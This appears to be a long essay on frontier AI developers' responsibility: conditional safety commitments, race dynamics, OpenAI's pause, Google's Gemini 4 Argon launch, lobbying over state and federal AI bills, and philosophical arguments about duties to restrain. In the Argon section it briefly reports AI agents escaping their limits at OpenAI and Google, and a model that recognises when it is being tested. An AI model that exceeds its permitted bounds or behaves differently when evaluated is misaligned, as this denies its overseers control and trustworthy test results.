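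| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their level of protection, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for the most dangerous case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but this isn't a promise to pause.

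The second commitment is also easy to escape, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of proving itself careful, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41%.

### Protection or excuse

There are good reasons for clauses like these. A company that promises to stop whatever happens gives its competitors a chance to overtake it, and the most careful developer may end up with no influence over the most capable systems. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports another of Anthropic's arguments. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company into very costly safeguards or even a pause.

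The race model partly supports Anthropic's worry. In a race between two teams with a gap of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader normally chooses a safety of 0.3. If the leader insists on 0.4, the other team cuts its safety to just under 0.1 and wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. But if the leader insists on 0.8, the other team can win with a safety of almost 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to about 50%. The cautious team still loses, but the world is safer because its competitor can win without taking such big risks. With more teams this benefit may disappear, since the remaining ones still race each other. Even so, losing the lead doesn't necessarily mean that restraint made things worse.

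Three features of a clause help to show whether it is protection or an excuse. One is where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it has confirmed that a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic's second commitment does not apply until Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Strong evidence is scarce in an industry this opaque, so the default will often remain in place.

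Another problem is that each company decides for itself whether the condition applies, and each stands to gain from a low opinion of its competitors. Such a clause would be harder to abuse if an outside body decided instead.

The last question is whether the company helps bring the condition about. A developer that really wants assurance should make its own precautions easy to verify, so others have less reason to doubt it. Anthropic does some of this. It publishes risk reports, aims to have outsiders review them, and says conditional commitments can help only if developers invest in showing they are safe. A company that waits for evidence from its competitors while supplying none of its own has a much weaker excuse.

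Without such evidence, conditional promises may have no effect. If Google and Anthropic each wait to see what the other does, both can keep their word without taking any more care.

Critics of Anthropic also doubt that it is only protecting itself. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which includes the loss of unilateral commitments and a remark, made after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will treat every threat to its lead as a threat to safety, and will find it hard to stop for anyone. Yet Zvi says Amodei has admitted that a developer can race to the top from second place.

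The appendix may already matter. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short item the Swedish site produced with AI, cites a November Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It also quotes critics of a race towards AI that can build itself. If the activated part is the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's first two commitments now depend on how it assesses its competitors.

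### Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's pause

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later, at a time when OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. At first glance, this looks like free riding, because one company held back for safety and its competitor took the opportunity to move ahead.

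But Google's plans were older than the pause. In July, Pichai said the company wanted to compete "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out" and was already putting much of its computing power into that (9to5Google, 2026). Google was also late, since its previous flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had been due in June and never appeared. The company had good reason to release a strong model as soon as it could, whatever OpenAI was doing, so the date is poor evidence that Google was exploiting the pause.

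Google also describes a careful launch. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google first gave access to a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence, and planned to widen access once it considered the model robust enough. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* adds that US government agencies were among the testers, and that Google was monitoring the model's reasoning and actions so that it could step in.

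The restricted period lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google had taken longer over Argon than over its other models but did not say how much longer, so Google's delay is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

Google disclosed a lot about Gemini 4 Argon, which counts in its favour if the companies are in an assurance game. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outsiders. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi welcomed the 217-page report but found it frustrating, because many scores were hard to interpret and some comparisons seemed chosen to flatter the new model. He also noted that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of its risk thresholds, and that the model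 was much better than its predecessors at recognising when it was being tested. Extra weeks of testing are less useful if a model behaves differently when tested.

Free riding doesn't require a plan, though. Someone who would have taken the bus anyway still rides free if they don't buy a ticket. Google was free riding if it gained from OpenAI's restraint without contributing its own share.

Google probably did gain from OpenAI's pause. Argon beat the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, though one possible challenger, GPT-6.1 Astra, was missing. In Argon's first 72 hours, customers used it about three times as heavily as they had used Gemini 3. But nobody can say how much of this success resulted from the pause, which applied to training and internal work. OpenAI still released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the same week as Argon.

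Whether Google did its share depends on what that share was. OpenAI stopped because its own agents had escaped their limits. A company is obliged to fix its own faults anyway, and its competitors don't have to stop work because of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes the company's pauses to the time it needs to meet its own safety standards, and doesn't present them as a favour to the industry.

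That defence works only if the fault was OpenAI's alone, but Google's agents had also gone where they should not have. If all the leading developers have the same gaps in alignment, each of them should consider a precaution like OpenAI's pause, and 13 days of restricted access is a small contribution by comparison.

The stronger test is what Google does with its next model. OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. If Google adopts a similar rule after seeing OpenAI follow it, that would suggest Google had been waiting for assurance. If OpenAI slows its training to meet the rule and Google uses the time to pull further ahead, the charge of free riding will be much harder to answer.

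## Passing responsibility to governments

In 2023 the hosts of Hard Fork asked Pichai why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to pause. He first answered that other companies might carry on, which is the free-rider problem again. He then said he saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). He may well have been right, because only a government can bind every developer at once. But a company can also say much the same thing to avoid a job that is partly its own.

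### Displacement, diffusion and many hands

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people do harm without feeling guilty, which he called moral disengagement. He described eight ways people do this, such as using euphemisms or blaming the victim. Two of the eight concern responsibility. In displacement, people see themselves as following an authority's orders and hold the authority responsible for the results. The usual example is Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, where many volunteers kept giving a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because the experimenter told them to. In diffusion, a group shares responsibility in a way that leaves no member feeling responsible. This can happen when a committee makes a decision or when a harmful job is split into parts that each look harmless.

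Bandura's concept of displacement of responsibility fits AI developers only loosely. No government ordered Google to build Gemini, and none has offered to answer for the consequences. A developer who says that regulation will take care of the danger is appealing to an authority that hasn't acted yet. This is a weaker excuse than that of Milgram's volunteers, who had an experimenter in the room giving them instructions.

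Diffusion of responsibility is a better description. If all of humanity is going to deal with the risk, as Pichai told Fridman, then everyone is responsible for it and it is hard to say who has failed to act.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about a related difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson wanted to hold individuals responsible for what they personally contributed, unless they acted under compulsion or could not have known better. He rejected two common alternatives, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation. He also gave little weight to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing.

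An AI catastrophe would probably involve many hands too. One company trains the model, another supplies the computing power, a regulator doesn't look closely enough, and a legislature fails to pass a bill. Each can truthfully say that the others also had to fail. But if responsibility depends on contribution, as Thompson thought, there isn't a fixed amount of it. Even if Congress is badly at fault for passing no law, the developer is just as responsible for what it built.

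### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

Many specialists seem to agree. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

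The experts rated how responsible each group was for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually got 2 or 3, although the experts thought that these people and AI users were the most exposed to harm.

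The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so an expert could call both developers and governments primarily responsible. Some experts put governments first. One wrote that governance bodies have "extreme responsibility", even more than private companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. But the panel as a whole did not support the idea that governments' responsibility reduces that of developers.

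The study can't settle who ought to act, though, because a single rating combined that question with who is able to act and who causes the harm. The experts may have given governments a 5 mainly because they have the power to act, and developers a 5 mainly because they create the danger. The experts may also have been more worried than average, since some volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not resolve them.

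They do warn that when many parties share responsibility, it can end up with nobody, which they call an "accountability sink". They also worry that developers and governments will both weaken rather than make up for each other's failures, because competition tempts developers to press for weaker rules. They call the developers' incentives moral hazard, but most of what they describe is an externality as this report uses the terms.

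The experts' risk estimates also bear on Pichai's optimism. They estimated that under business as usual, dangerous AI capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at about 12% if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". By these estimates, such efforts would remove a little under half of the risk. The experts may have pictured very different policies, and they are not proven forecasters. Still, anyone relying on governments to reduce a high risk to a low one is probably counting on measures more drastic than pragmatic regulation.

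### How to recognise proper deference

Companies have good reasons to leave some decisions to governments. Shareholders, for example, have no special right to decide for everyone else how much danger to accept in exchange for new medicines. A chief executive who says that the public should decide may be showing proper respect for democracy.

Suppose the manager of a chemical plant thinks parliament should set the limit on what factories put into the river. If he keeps his own discharge low while parliament debates, he is deferring to it. If he discharges as much as he likes and complains that nobody has set a limit, he is displacing his responsibility onto parliament. Three questions help to tell the two apart:

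1. Does the company act before the law requires it to?
2. Does it back a specific binding text, and refrain from paying to defeat it?
3. Does it accept the costs that the rule would impose on itself?

Early action shows that the company thinks at least part of the job is its own. The question about a specific text matters because a company can call for "regulation" for years without consequence, whereas a bill might pass. The question about costs matters because a company can easily support a rule that mainly burdens others.

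These tests can be wrong. A company may fail them because it honestly objects to a badly written bill, and another may pass all three because the rule would hurt its competitors more. The tests are meant to detect displaced responsibility, and they don't show whether the rule is good.

### Google's two answers

Pichai's 2023 answer to the open letter was weak because he said that only governments could make a pause work but didn't ask them to impose one. The letter's signatories had already asked for the government involvement he said was missing, calling for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly pause on their own. Mollman reports that Pichai agreed AI needed regulation, and wanted it done well, but did not back a moratorium.

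He named no law and offered no step that Google would take in the meantime. He may have thought a pause was a bad idea, which would be a respectable view, but in that case the absence of governments wasn't his real reason. He was speaking in the week the letter came out, though, and he suggested everyone needed more time to think.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in a July 2026 essay. He proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in the United States, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body could become stricter if the danger grew, and could coordinate a slowdown.

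Hassabis was confident that people can solve the technical problems together, but only with enough time and space. Zvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes his next sentence: "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that." Hassabis, who works at Pichai's company, comes close to rebutting him here. He shares Pichai's faith in human ingenuity but doesn't think society has started to correct course.

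Google could follow most of this proposal without waiting for anyone, and it partly did so when US government agencies tested Gemini 4 Argon before the wider release. But Hassabis gave few details and did not tie his idea to a bill. The burden on Google would be small at first, because the company would spend time testing a model anyway and would lose little by sharing it for 30 days. A coordinated slowdown would be very expensive, but he did not say what would trigger one.

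Zvi collected several objections. Nate Soares complained that the body Hassabis proposed would evaluate whether models are dangerous with "no plan for what to do once they are". Eli Tyre asked whether a company could escape review by never releasing its model and using it internally to build stronger ones. Peter Wildeford thought FINRA was a poor model, with a heightened risk of capture by the industry. Zvi agreed that FINRA has a real government regulator behind it to oversee brokers, and that AI would need one too. Judged by these objections, Hassabis's proposal was useful but left the hardest decisions to a body without clear power to make them.

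### Amodei's request to Congress

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that legislation takes time and AI is moving fast, so companies should set standards together in parallel with regulation. He asked for government support only where companies would struggle to cooperate legally without it. This division of labour is reasonable because it gives governments only the part that companies can't do.

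On 30 November he asked Congress for binding limits. He presented them as an early outline with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block the dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
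- After a big advance, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to help build its successors.
- Developers could not go past certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a government agency would set the capability thresholds and could extend the waiting period considerably. It also reports that Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

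Anthropic had already given outside evaluators access and delayed its next training run, so it at least partly meets the test of acting early. The waiting period would also hurt the company, since a developer that relies on its newest model for research would lose two or three months of that help with each big advance.

Amodei also opposed two things that companies often want from regulation. Zvi quotes him as saying that complying with the new law should not protect a developer from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Keeping liability matters because, in the worked example of moral hazard, it was the firm's only incentive to take care.

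His support for specific legislation is more mixed. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills that he asked Congress to pass: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. All three would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Their costs would fall mostly on the companies that sell this hardware and on Chinese developers, and hardly at all on Anthropic. He gave only an outline of the limits that would bind Anthropic.

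Anthropic has previously backed laws that apply to itself. Amodei wrote in June that the company had helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By then he thought transparency was no longer enough and wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them.

Amodei could also have supported a stricter bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes one from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei opposes even a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build superintelligent AI first. He gave his reasons for rejecting the bill and proposed an alternative, so the rejection doesn't displace responsibility. But it does mean that he wants the government to steer a race he thinks Anthropic should stay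 in.

### OpenAI's appeal to society

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei published his. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and these limits could loosen as safety improves. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own models' scores.

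OpenAI does well on early action, given its pause in September. It is also giving competitors information it considers sensitive. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future.

But they give no role to a legislature, a regulator or a court, and leave developers to agree on the standards among themselves. How far AI should surpass human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman says much the same. Society can't answer a question like that without some procedure, such as a vote in Congress. If no one says who will decide, the companies will keep deciding by default.

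Using perplexity as the measure makes this gap worse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed a threshold, and the proposal gives nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

It would be unfair to judge OpenAI's whole policy by one short statement. In June it had published a blueprint for a federal framework, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) went through the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI evidently sees a role for government, so it is strange that its leaders left the government out when they wrote about what they call one of the most consequential questions of our time.

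### Letters, lobbyists and election money

Making statements like these takes less money and effort than opposing a law or funding an election campaign. So it makes sense to compare them with what the companies did when legislators proposed binding legislation.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue them. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Meta also opposed it, and Google asked for substantial changes. Anthropic first wanted Wiener to remove the state's power to penalise a company when no harm had yet occurred. After he made some of the changes it had asked for, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably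 outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

Its successor, SB 53, mostly requires transparency, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic had endorsed it three weeks earlier. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal arrangements. Meta lobbied against the bill but later called it a positive step. Trade groups that Google belongs to also opposed it.

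The next fight was over federal preemption, which means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The industry sensibly argues that fifty sets of rules could contradict one another, and that small businesses would struggle most to cope. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, made this argument in a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

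But much of the campaign for preemption would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without including any federal safety rules. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Google, Meta and others urged the Senate to keep the moratorium. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

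| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal preemption | Election money, to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Asked for large changes | Left opposition to trade groups | Asked the White House for it in 2025 | No large AI committee of its own |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for an exemption based on other rules | Asked the White House for it in 2025 | None from the company; $25 million from Brockman and his wife |
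| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed | Opposed the moratorium; would accept preemption by a strong federal law | $20 million |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | About $65 million |

The money went to groups that try to influence elections. Brockman and his wife gave theirs to Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national AI policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. OpenAI said it had not contributed. Meta set up committees to support state politicians who favour the AI industry. Anthropic gave to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These sums date from before the main election campaign, so the final totals will be higher.

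Brockman's actions are the hardest to reconcile. In November he co-signed a call for shared standards that developers would have to meet before making their models more capable. He had also helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who wrote binding rules for those developers. For most of this period no national rule was close to passing, so weakening state regulation meant having fewer rules overall, even if he opposed state rules only because he wanted national ones.

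AI companies have often said that safety is a federal matter while opposing state laws. This passes the responsibility to a federal government that isn't taking it. Rubenstein (2026) argues instead, in *The Myth of Inevitability*, that states have a moral duty to protect people if Congress won't.

Altman has also changed his mind about what the federal government should do. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. There is nothing wrong with changing one's mind, but he supported regulation most strongly when no bill was in sight.

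A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws. In June, Amodei had been willing to accept preemption if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. By the end of November, he wanted the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed. It is unclear how much of this shift came from conviction and how much from the reaction to the leak.

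Congress was moving in the same direction. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The bill is now an unusually clear case for the test about binding texts. It has a number and named authors, and it covers only developers that train very large models. A company that wants a federal law can either support it or explain what is wrong with it.

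### Why a company shouldn't decide alone

Some people would say that all this asks the wrong thing of companies. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, argues that the pace of AI is too important to leave to the laboratories. As prime minister in 2023 he said that developers should not be "marking their own homework", because they compete to build the best models fastest and because only governments can properly assess threats to national security. On this view Pichai was right to say that a pause needed governments. (Sunak has since become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.)

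In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar case against Amodei in particular. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If a private company decides when the industry should slow down, it can presumably also decide when the danger is over.

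These are good arguments for giving governments authority over the pace, but much weaker arguments for a company to go at full speed until governments use that authority. Nobody elected Google to slow AI down or to speed it up, and only speeding it up exposes the public to a risk it hasn't agreed to. If a company limits itself, Congress can still decide later, but Congress may lose that chance if the company builds something it can't control.

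Restraint isn't always harmless. A company exercises considerable power over everyone else when it withholds a model that can find security flaws, or gives it only to chosen customers. Delaying a model that would have helped cure a disease can also lead to deaths. A public body should therefore review some private decisions about caution, and a company that wants to show deference could publish its reasons and accept that the body may overrule it.

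Sunak's record shows why waiting for governments is risky. He said in the same speech that developers shouldn't mark their own homework and that Britain would not rush to regulate. His government set up an institute that tested models largely through voluntary agreements with the companies. The government and the companies could each reasonably think that the other was doing something important, and for a while neither had a binding rule to follow.

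### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, and that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using a sophisticated strategy to capture regulators by spreading fear. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

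If Sacks is right, then passing the three tests proves little, because Anthropic would be asking for rules in order to profit from them. The worry has some basis. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $50 million. A speed limit may also benefit the leading company, because it stops rivals from overtaking it as easily by automating research faster.

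Amodei replied that the laws Anthropic supported leave small companies alone. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $5 million would be at most 1% of revenue. The failed Utah bill set the same threshold for its heaviest duties, and the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that train a model with enormous amounts of computing power. These thresholds are a fairly good answer to the charge about start-ups, but a weaker one for a company like Cohere if it grows large enough to challenge the leaders and then has to follow rules they helped write.

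UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks regulatory capture usually happens over years and mostly in private, whereas the argument about AI is taking place in public, and the public is wary of the industry. A draft bill that a company circulates privately in Congress is closer to the capture Tabarrok describes, which is one reason the leak was embarrassing.

The contents of a proposal are better evidence than the motives of whoever makes it. A company trying to capture its regulator would want protection from lawsuits and a single federal rule that states couldn't strengthen. In November Amodei argued against protection from lawsuits and mostly against such a federal rule. He still wants the government to act against Chinese competitors, which would benefit Anthropic. But a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public, and the companies lobbying against regulation have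 commercial interests too.

There has also been little regulatory capture so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his own company. For now, suspicions of capture like Vance's may be shaping policy more than capture itself. Developers who ask for limits can best answer these suspicions by accepting the limits themselves first. Sacks was taunting Anthropic and OpenAI when he dared them to do this, but self-imposed limits are the only kind that can't shut out a competitor.

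## Whether predicting a correction creates a duty to help bring it about

Accepting limits first may be a good tactic for a developer that wants to be believed. It is harder to say whether it is also a duty, and it isn't obvious that predicting a correction makes any difference. A weather forecaster has no duty to keep people dry, but Pichai runs one of the companies whose conduct the correction would have to change. There are at least four ways to argue that this gives him, or Google, a duty to help bring the correction about. Most of them come from philosophers writing about promises, politics or the climate.

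### The forecaster is part of the forecast

The first argument is a reconstruction from Pichai's own words, and relies on the fact that "all of humanity" includes Google:

1. Pichai predicts that all of humanity will align against the danger in time.
2. Google is part of humanity, and the systems it builds are part of the danger.
3. So the prediction can come true only if Google changes course or somebody makes it change.
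4. If Pichai expects Google to change by its own choice, he should be able to say when, or what would trigger the change.
5. If he expects somebody to force the change, he should at least not resist.

Step 3 would fail if Google already did everything a united humanity could ask of it, but Pichai doesn't claim that. He told Kantrowitz that the industry needs to "constantly up our game" and set aside time and computing power for safe deployment. Step 3 would also fail if everyone else could manage without Google. In the earlier example of five developers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 41% to just under 10% if all five are careful, but only to 17% if one isn't, so a single company can nearly double the remaining risk.

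The obvious objection is that predicting a change doesn't oblige anyone to help make it. A landlord who predicts that the city will introduce rent control hasn't agreed to lower his rents, and he may even campaign against the law. Likewise, Pichai can expect a correction without having a duty to help bring it about.

But the landlord is predicting what other people will do to him. Elizabeth Anscombe began *Intention* (1957) by contrasting two remarks about one's own future. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" expresses an intention, because the speaker decides whether to go. For the chief executive of Google, slowing Google down is much more like taking a walk. If he says only that the company will probably slow down at some point, he is treating his own decision as something that will happen to him.

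This reply covers only what Google chooses to do. If Pichai expects governments to force Google to change, he is in much the same position as the landlord, and step 5 looks doubtful. People can predict a law and lobby against it without contradiction. But lobbying makes the correction less likely, so an executive who fights every binding rule can't also cite the correction as a reason for optimism. He can still oppose a bad bill if he would accept some other bill.

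Pichai could also avoid the argument by giving up his optimism. An executive who expects no correction and races anyway is alarming but consistent. So the argument shows only that Pichai should either say what Google will do or stop making the forecast. To show that racing is wrong, we need a premise about what developers owe other people.

### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart supplied one such premise in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play. Applied to AI, it gives the following argument:

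1. Some developers accept costly limits under a shared set of rules.
2. The limits make everyone safer, including people at a developer that hasn't accepted them.
3. The rules are fair.
4. Anyone who benefits from other people's restraint under fair rules owes them similar restraint.
5. So the remaining developer must accept the limits too.

Robert Nozick argued against step 4 in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and give each resident a day on which to entertain the others with records, news and stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening. After 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day, because people can't force a benefit on you and then demand something in return. The same objection would apply to Google, which never asked OpenAI to pause.

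The philosopher A. John Simmons later thought that only benefits people accept, not those they merely receive, could create duties of fair play. On that view, Google owes nothing for benefiting from a safer world, since it can't avoid doing so. But a developer that tries to win the customers of a competitor that has slowed down is accepting a benefit.

George Klosko went further, arguing that some goods, such as national defence, are so indispensable that we can presume everyone wants them, and that people owe a fair share of the burden of providing them even if they never asked for them. Avoiding a global catastrophe is about as clear an example of such a good as there could be. Nobody at Google can sincerely say they would rather not stay alive, in the way that Nozick's resident can say he would rather have had a quiet street and a free day.

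Step 1 of the argument is harder to defend. OpenAI paused to fix its own faults and asked nothing of Google, so there was no joint enterprise in which Google could shirk its share. The White House accord, which Google signed, is a joint enterprise of sorts, but it covers only internal controls and outside checks. Fair play therefore requires Google to honour the accord, but would require it to slow down only once competitors were doing so under a fair rule.

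Pichai's forecast implies that something like this rule is coming. A developer that used the time before it arrives to get as far ahead as possible wouldn't be breaking any existing rule, but its competitors would have good reason to complain when it joined them and kept its lead.

### The duty to create institutions that don't exist yet

Rawls also thought that people have some duties whether or not they have accepted any benefits. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he included a duty to support just institutions where they exist and help establish them where they don't, at least when we can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". This leads to a simpler argument:

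1. No existing institution can both limit the risk from frontier AI and share the burden fairly.
2. Everyone has a duty to help create just institutions that are missing, if the cost to them is not too great.
3. A frontier developer can help at a bearable cost, because it knows things that legislators need to know.
4. So a frontier developer must help.

Philosophers have argued for two decades about how much a duty like this requires in the case of climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun. He works through many moral principles and finds none that shows it is. He argues that one drive makes no more difference to the climate than a quart of water makes to a river that is about to flood anyway. He thinks people should instead try to get their governments to act.

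Baylor Johnson had reached a similar conclusion in 2003 about overused shared resources. He argued that each user should work for a collective agreement but need not cut back alone, because the others may take whatever that user leaves.

If this is right, a developer could race as hard as it likes while working for a rule that would bind everyone. Pichai's answer to the 2023 open letter, that a pause needed governments, would then be only part of a good defence, which would also require some work to get governments to act.

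But a frontier developer has far more influence over AI risk than someone out for a Sunday drive has over the climate. In the five-developer example, one company's care reduces the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points even if no other company is careful. Even Sinnott-Armstrong's driver may do more harm than it seems. John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death to one or two people.

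Marion Hourdequin answered Johnson in 2010 by arguing that someone who campaigns for emissions cuts while making none lacks integrity, and that his example teaches others the cause isn't serious. Her argument has some force for AI companies, because Vance and others already suspect their motives. Restraint can therefore be part of working for a rule, even when it achieves little by itself.

People can disagree about what counts as "too much cost". Supporting a bill costs little, but complying with it might cost Google billions. Still, a rule that binds every developer should cost each of them less than holding back alone, since none can take advantage of the others' restraint. A company also probably shouldn't count all its lost profits as a cost if it would have earned them by exposing strangers to a risk they hadn't agreed to.

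The duty requires a developer to support some institution but leaves it free to choose which, and Amodei and Hassabis have proposed rather different ones. A pessimist could say that any effort would be wasted, but someone who believes, as Pichai forecasts, that humanity will come together has to expect the effort to have a good chance of succeeding.

### What listeners can rely on

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why it can be wrong to let people down even if you never made a promise. He imagines a man stranded in a strange land whose spear has landed across a river, while a stranger's boomerang has landed on the man's side. The man leads the stranger to expect that he will return the boomerang if he gets his spear back. The stranger throws the spear across, and the man walks off into the woods with it. He has wronged the stranger even if the two have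 no custom of promising.

Scanlon proposed several principles for such cases. People must take due care not to give others reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, if the others could suffer a significant loss by relying on those expectations. Someone who has already created such an expectation, deliberately or negligently, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. A stricter principle covers people who deliberately give an assurance that the other person wants, and it normally requires them to do what they said.

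Applied to Pichai, the argument runs as follows:

1. By predicting that all of humanity will align, Pichai leads people to expect that Google will do its part.
2. Some of them, such as legislators, may put off precautions of their own as a result.
3. They could lose a great deal if Google then doesn't do its part.
4. Anyone who creates an expectation like this must take care that it is true or help to prevent the loss.
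5. So Google must do its part or warn people in time that it won't.

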